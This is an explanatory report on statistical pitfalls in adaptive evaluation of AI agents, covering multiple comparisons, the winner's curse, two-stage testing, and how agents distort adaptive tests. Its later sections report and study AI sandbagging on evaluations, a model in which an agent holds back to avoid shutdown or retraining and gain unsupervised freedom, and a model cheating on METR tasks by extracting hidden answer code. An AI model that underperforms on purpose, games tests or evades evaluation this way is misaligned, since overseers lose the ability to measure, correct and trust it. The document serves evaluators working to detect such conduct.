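The threshold limits the error for each pair of neighbours, but not for the whole ranking. If each pair has a 2.5% chance of being in the wrong order and the errors are independent, a ranking of four models has a 7% chance of containing at least one error, and a ranking of 20 models has a 38% chance. The rule also applies its threshold after every question and uses an ordinary normal approximation, so the true error rate for a pair could exceed 2.5%. An evaluator who wants at most a 5% chance of any error among 20 models could divide that 5% among the 19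 pairs of neighbours and use confidence sequences, though the test would take longer.

The same problem arises when an examiner tests many explanations for an agent's failures. In the invented purchasing example, a similar policy reduced correct runs from eight to three out of eight, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in 40 comparisons. If the examiner had tested 20 suspected causes, none of them real, the examiner would have a 40% chance of finding at least one gap that large. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by 20 to correct for this gives 0.25%, and with eight runs of each version, only a gap of eight to one or larger would meet that threshold.

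### Reporting the best of several candidates

Developers often use a benchmark to choose among prompts or scaffolds, then report the winner's score on the same tasks. That score is usually too high, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose ten scaffolds all have a true pass rate of 60%, and a developer tries each on 50 tasks. If their results are independent, the highest score will average about 71%.

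*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN for reporting results after such a search. The developer ends the search, freezes a shortlist of candidates, and sets aside questions that the search did not use. SIREN splits these questions in half at random ten times. In each split, one half determines how much weight each candidate gets and the other half provides the scores. SIREN averages the weighted scores over the ten splits, then estimates the uncertainty by giving random weights to the questions. This estimate accounts for each question's effect on both the choice of candidates and their scores.

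SIREN's weights change gradually with the candidates' scores. If it instead picked only the best candidate in each split, one question could reverse the choice between two nearly equal candidates, which would make the uncertainty hard to estimate. In simulations with candidates of similar quality, 95% intervals for gradual weights contained the true value 93.7% to 96.0% of the time. Picking only the best candidate lowered this to as little as 89.8%.

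Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to 11 language models on mathematics and law questions. They generated candidate prompts by random search or with DSPy, a program that improves prompts automatically. The table shows how many percentage points each reported score was above or below a reference value, on average.

| Questions and search method | Winner, scored on the questions that selected it | Winner, scored on held-out questions over ten splits | SIREN |
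|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The first column of numbers exaggerates the winner's curse, because the reference value uses SIREN's own gradual weights. At the setting in these experiments, those weights are nearly equal. Two candidates that score 35% and 25% receive weights of about 52% and 48%, so SIREN would report about 30%, but a developer would probably use the first candidate and get closer to 35%. Scoring the winner on held-out questions avoids reusing data but still selects a single candidate. The gap between the two winner columns, 0.7 to 0.9 points in every row, is therefore a better estimate of the winner's curse here. This estimate may still be slightly too high, since the held-out method picks its winner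 from half as many questions and may pick a worse one.

SIREN's intervals are also conditional on the completed search, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the developer repeated the search and got a different shortlist.

### Exploring first, then confirming

The simplest way to avoid most of these problems is to divide the evaluation into two stages. In the first, the examiner can adapt freely by writing new tasks, following up on failures, replaying steps and stopping at any point. Before the second, the evaluator writes down one claim to test, the agent's exact version, a new set of tasks, the number of runs, the verifier and the result that would confirm the claim. The agent then attempts those tasks, which stay fixed regardless of its results. An ordinary confidence interval or hypothesis test that uses only the second-stage results is valid, however the first stage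 produced the claim.

Clinical trials use a more elaborate version of this design, in which first-stage results can determine the number of patients or the choice of treatment in the second stage. Brannath and Fischer describe ways to combine the evidence from both stages. One method is to multiply the two p-values, where a p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. For an overall error rate of 5%, the product must be 0.0087 or less. If the first stage gives a p-value of 0.10, the second needs only a p-value of 0.087 or less, instead of the usual 0.05.

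Evaluators of agents often can't make this saving, because it requires a valid p-value from the first stage. If the examiner thought of a claim only after seeing the first-stage results, those results don't provide a valid p-value for it. If the examiner chose the claim from a list written in advance, the p-value has to account for every claim on the list.

Suppose the first stage suggests that an agent confuses similar policies, and the evaluator expects adding a similar policy to lower its success rate from 90% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of confirming that drop, the evaluator needs about 32 runs with the similar policy and 32 without it. At the average of $48.40 per run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, these runs would cost about $3,100 on top of the first stage. If the true drop is only from 90% to 80%, the evaluator needs about 200 runs of each version, which would cost more than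 $19,000. Evaluators should plan for a smaller effect than the first stage showed, because they probably followed up on the suspected weakness that looked largest, and the largest estimate tends to be too high (the winner's curse).

The number of runs needed grows faster than the number of claims to confirm. With five claims, the threshold for each falls from 5% to 1%, so confirming a drop from 90% to 60% takes about 48 runs of each version instead of 32. The total is about 480 runs, or fewer if some claims can share the same comparison tasks. The second stage is still quick because all its runs can take place at once.

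Evaluators also have to keep producing new tasks. Once a developer uses the second-stage results to change the agent, or an examiner uses them to revise the claim, those tasks become part of the exploration. Evaluators then need to test the next claim on tasks that neither the developer nor the examiner has seen.

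## Can an agent distort a test that reacts to it?

Statistical corrections for adaptive selection assume that each result accurately reflects the agent's ability. But an agent can fail on purpose, pass by cheating, or learn from one task how to do the next. Such a result changes the score on any test, and on an adaptive test it also changes which tasks the agent receives next.

### One misleading result

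Suppose an examiner has four runs to find the longest expense claim an agent can handle, up to 15 lines. The examiner starts at eight lines and halves the remaining range after each result. For simplicity, the agents pass every claim up to their limit and fail every longer one, except for one deliberate failure and one pass by cheating.

| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Estimated limit |
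|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can handle 12 lines | 8 lines, pass | 12 lines, pass | 14 lines, fail | 13 lines, fail | 12 lines |
| The same, but fails run 1 on purpose | 8 lines, fail | 4 lines, pass | 6 lines, pass | 7 lines, pass | 7 lines |
| Can handle 6 lines | 8 lines, fail | 4 lines, pass | 6 lines, pass | 7 lines, fail | 6 lines |
| The same, but cheats in run 1 | 8 lines, pass | 12 lines, fail | 10 lines, fail | 9 lines, fail | 8 lines |

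The deliberate failure makes the agent's measured ability five lines too low. The agent passes everything afterwards, but it never receives a claim longer than seven lines, so no later result contradicts the first. After the cheating, the examiner gives the agent claims of nine to twelve lines, all above its real level, and never tries the six- and seven-line claims that would show its limit.

A staircase can recover from one misleading result. Ability estimates from a calibrated pool can too, but sometimes slowly. *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* (Rulison and Loken, 2009) showed that in adaptive tests for people, early mistakes by able students can lead to considerable underestimation of their ability even after 45 questions. Lucky guesses by weak students at the start did much less harm. The usual model for multiple-choice questions allows for lucky guesses, so a surprising correct answer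 has little effect on the estimate. The model makes no similar allowance for slips by able students.

Agents rarely complete a long task by guessing, and the Rasch model in *Agent psychometrics* does not account for lucky guesses. Passing a task by cheating could therefore distort the estimate of an agent's ability as much as failing one deliberately.

Rulison and Loken reduced the damage from early mistakes partly by using a model in which even the most able student has less than a 100% chance of success. Under the Rasch model, an agent whose ability is five units above a task's difficulty fails it 0.7% of the time. With a 98% ceiling on the chance of success, it fails 2.7% of the time, so a failure is less surprising and lowers the ability estimate less. The ceiling has this effect whether the failure was deliberate or accidental, but it also makes the test slower to detect a real weakness.

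### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on an evaluation sandbagging. *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, a note on human testing, describes the temptation to fail the first questions of an adaptive test in order to get easier ones and a higher success rate. An agent that hides a dangerous skill would instead aim for a low estimate of its ability.

One way to detect sandbagging is to look for improbable patterns of results. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of two easy tasks and a 10% chance of passing each of two hard ones. The chance that it passes both easy tasks and fails both hard ones is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The chance of the reverse is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Both patterns contain two passes, but the reverse suggests that something other than ability affected the results. Person-fit statistics measure how well a pattern of results fits the agent's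 estimated ability.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested such a statistic on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The researchers told language models that the models were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This made the models refuse more requests than usual and look safer than they were. The instruction applied to every request (uniform), only to the kind of harm that the model handled worst (targeted), or only when a certain phrase appeared (triggered).

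The researchers compared each run with the results of 171 models that had received no such instruction, and set the alarm to flag 10% of those. As a separate check, they estimated the model's ability from 40 requests and compared it with an earlier estimate for the same model.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by response pattern | Typical shift in ability |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of harm | 90% | 0.24 to 0.35 |
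| Requests with the phrase | 97% | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Every request | 35% | 1.69 |

A model that acts more cautiously than usual on every request looks like one that is always cautious, so checking its response pattern seldom detects the change. The comparison with the earlier estimate flagged 84% of these runs. Together, the two checks detected 94% to 97% of the runs in each group.

Even a good detection rate can leave evaluators with many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 agents sandbag and the checks catch 19 of them, a 10% false-alarm rate also flags 98 honest agents. The 10% applies to the response-pattern check alone, and adding a second check can only increase it. The comparison with an earlier estimate works only if the model behaved normally when the evaluator made that estimate, and a new model has no earlier estimate.

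The experiment had only about 30 runs in each group. The models followed a prompt, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model trained to scheme might be harder to catch. The experiment also measured refusals, so nobody knows whether the detection rates would be similar for agents that deliberately fail long tasks.

Another check comes from clinical psychology. On multiple-choice questions, a person who doesn't know the answers should score at about chance level. With four options and 100 questions, guessing gives a score of 15 or lower only about 1% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The check has no obvious equivalent for an expense claim, where an agent that doesn't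 know what to do will fail.

### When the test picks the tasks, the pattern disappears

The usual person-fit statistics follow a different distribution when a test is adaptive, so alarm thresholds from ordinary tests don't apply (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2001, *CUSUM-Based Person-Fit Statistics for Adaptive Testing*).

In the extreme case where the examiner always finds a task that the agent has a 50% chance of passing, every pattern of four results has the same probability, 1 in 16. No pattern is more suspicious than another, because there are no easy tasks for an able agent to fail.

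Their alternative looks for long runs of unexpected passes or failures. It scores each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, subtracts the predicted chance of passing, and keeps a running total of the differences. Five failures in a row on tasks with a 50% predicted chance of passing bring the total to −2.5. When an agent performs at its estimated level, its passes and failures tend to cancel out. In van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer's comparison, this method detected misfitting responses better than other statistics did.

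An examiner can also look at how the ability estimate changes during the test. Rulison and Loken describe tests in which the estimate drops at first and then climbs until the last question, which suggests that the person's true ability is higher than the final estimate. The examiner can extend the test when this happens. But an agent that learns as it works could produce the same pattern, and this check would miss an agent that underperforms throughout.

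### Incentives to hold back

An agent has a reason to underperform if a high score leads to worse treatment. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) study this in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, using a mathematical model and simulations without language models.

In their model, an agent goes through 50 tasks designed to reveal dangerous abilities. On each one, it chooses among five actions whose average danger scores range from 2.4 to 78.4. The agent prefers dangerous outcomes, so the danger score is also its reward. If its total score reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it, and it loses the reward it has collected. If the total stays below the limit, the agent can act without supervision for another T′ steps. At any point in the evaluation, its expected future reward under the best strategy is

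expected reward from the remaining tasks + P(staying below the limit) × T′ × 78.4.

When the limit is 200 and the agent has 100 unsupervised steps, the later reward is worth up to 7,840, while the agent must collect less than 200 during the evaluation to avoid being caught. Always choosing the most dangerous action would usually take it over the limit on the third task. The best strategy is therefore to hold back for most of the evaluation.

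Dyer and colleagues then tested whether the scores alone could distinguish this agent from an incapable one that always takes the safest action. They compared how likely each agent was to produce each sequence of scores. When the limit was 500, the test separated the two agents almost perfectly, however long the unsupervised period. With a limit of 100 and 100 unsupervised steps, it was almost useless, because such a strict limit constrains a capable agent so much that it behaves almost exactly like an incapable one.

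The researchers conclude that sandbagging is easier to detect if the agent doesn't know how strict the limit is or how much freedom it may get later. But their test requires the evaluator to know what the agent believes about both, and it assumes that the agent follows the best strategy in their model. They acknowledge that an agent aware of the test could behave differently. They also compare the sandbagging agent with one that has almost no dangerous ability, and distinguishing it from a moderately capable agent could be harder.

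The model's tasks don't depend on earlier scores either. In an adaptive evaluation, a low score would also lead to easier tasks, which give the agent fewer chances to reveal its ability.

### A pass that may not count

Cheating can make even a large test hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by estimating the length of software tasks it could complete with a 50% success rate. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

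| How METR scored the cheating runs | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the cheating runs as failures can underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and may also favour the model if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

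METR's test wasn't adaptive. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted a suite of more than 100 coding tasks. METR could therefore calculate all three figures from the same runs.

An adaptive examiner would have to decide how to score a cheating run before choosing the next task. Suppose an agent cheats on an eight-hour task. If the run counts as a failure, the next task might take four hours. If it counts as a success, the next task might take 16 hours. If the examiner discards the run, the agent gets another eight-hour task. Each way of scoring would lead to a different test, and the evaluator would have the runs for only one of them.

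If the evaluator discovers the cheating later, a calibrated pool makes it possible to partly correct the result. The evaluator can change the false pass to a failure and estimate the ability again, but can't recover the runs that the examiner used on unsuitable tasks. Under the Rasch model, a task three units above the agent's ability provides 0.045 units of information, compared with 0.25 for a well-matched task, so the evaluator would need more than five runs on such tasks to learn as much as from one run on a well-matched task.

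### Learning between tasks

An agent can also distort an adaptive test without failing on purpose or cheating. Some scaffolds save notes, skills or lessons from earlier tasks, so the agent changes during the test even though the underlying model stays the same.

*What to Practice Next?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of tasks can affect what such an agent learns. Its system, SPG-Select, selects practice tasks rather than evaluating agents. After each task, it updates an estimate of several abilities, then favours tasks it predicts will raise the estimates of the weakest abilities. It treats each task as both a measurement of the agent and an event that may change the agent.

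The researchers tested SPG-Select with three kinds of memory and compared it with giving the practice tasks in random order. After practice, they froze the memory and gave the agent one attempt at each of a separate set of tasks. Depending on the kind of memory, one version of the system raised the average success rate by 1.5 to 13.2 percentage points on household tasks in ALFWorld, and by 0.9 to 3.1 points on online shopping tasks in WebShop. The averages come from only three repetitions, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The largest gain, from 26.1% to 39.3%, is less likely to be.

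Old results also become less useful as the agent changes. This version of SPG-Select regularly discards the data it uses to predict progress. When Zhang and colleagues kept all the data, success on ALFWorld was 0.7 to 7.5 points lower, although they ran this comparison only once for each kind of memory. They also stress that a rise in estimated ability doesn't directly measure learning, since a new result can correct an earlier estimate even when the agent hasn't changed.

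If an agent changes during a test, the evaluator has no single ability to estimate. Suppose an agent's ability rises by 0.1 after each of 20 tasks. Its chance of passing a task of difficulty 0 rises from 50% on the first task to 87% on the last. An estimate based on all 20 results falls between the agent's abilities at the start and end of the test and matches neither.

The order of the tasks makes this worse. A staircase usually starts with easy tasks, so the agent has practiced by the time it reaches the hard ones, and its boundary looks higher than a fresh agent's would. When an examiner bases new probes on the agent's failures, the agent gets the most practice on the demand that the examiner suspects. An agent that confuses two purchasing policies might save a note about the mistake and pass the next probe, and the examiner could wrongly conclude that the policies were never the problem.

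### What the safeguards cost

Resetting the agent's memory and files before every run prevents learning between tasks. But the results then describe a new agent, which may be misleading if users will let it build up memory for months. An evaluator can instead let the agent practise for an agreed period, save its memory and start every test task from that saved copy. The practice takes extra runs, and the results apply only to an agent with that amount of experience.

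Random order spreads the effects of learning evenly over easy and hard tasks. An adaptive test can't randomise every run, but the examiner can reserve one in five for a task drawn at random from the pool. These runs also help after a misleading result, since a random twelve-line claim could have revealed the ability that the invented agent hid. In a test of 40 runs, this would leave eight fewer for the most informative tasks.

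Repeating anchor tasks at the start and end can reveal a change in ability. To keep the agent from learning the anchors, the evaluator can run them with copies of the agent's memory and then discard the copies. Reliably detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 87% takes about 24 runs at each end. At the average of $48.40 per run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, these 48 runs would cost about $2,300. The anchors can also provide a baseline for detecting uniform underperformance in later tests, but only if the agent did its best the first time.

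Inspecting each pass before choosing the next task can keep a cheating run from influencing which task comes next. The main drawback is delay. If a person needs half an hour to inspect a trajectory, seven passes add three and a half hours to the test. When the inspection is inconclusive, the examiner can give another task of the same difficulty instead of moving up, which requires one more run. Evaluators should inspect failures just as carefully, since reviewing only one kind of result biases the pass rate.

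These safeguards and detection methods remain untested on adaptive evaluations of agents. Evaluators could test them directly by giving the same agent a fixed and an adaptive evaluation of equal length under three conditions: working normally, following an instruction to fail certain tasks, and working in an environment with a planted loophole. They would know which results were misleading, and could measure how far each one moved the estimate and how often the checks detected it.
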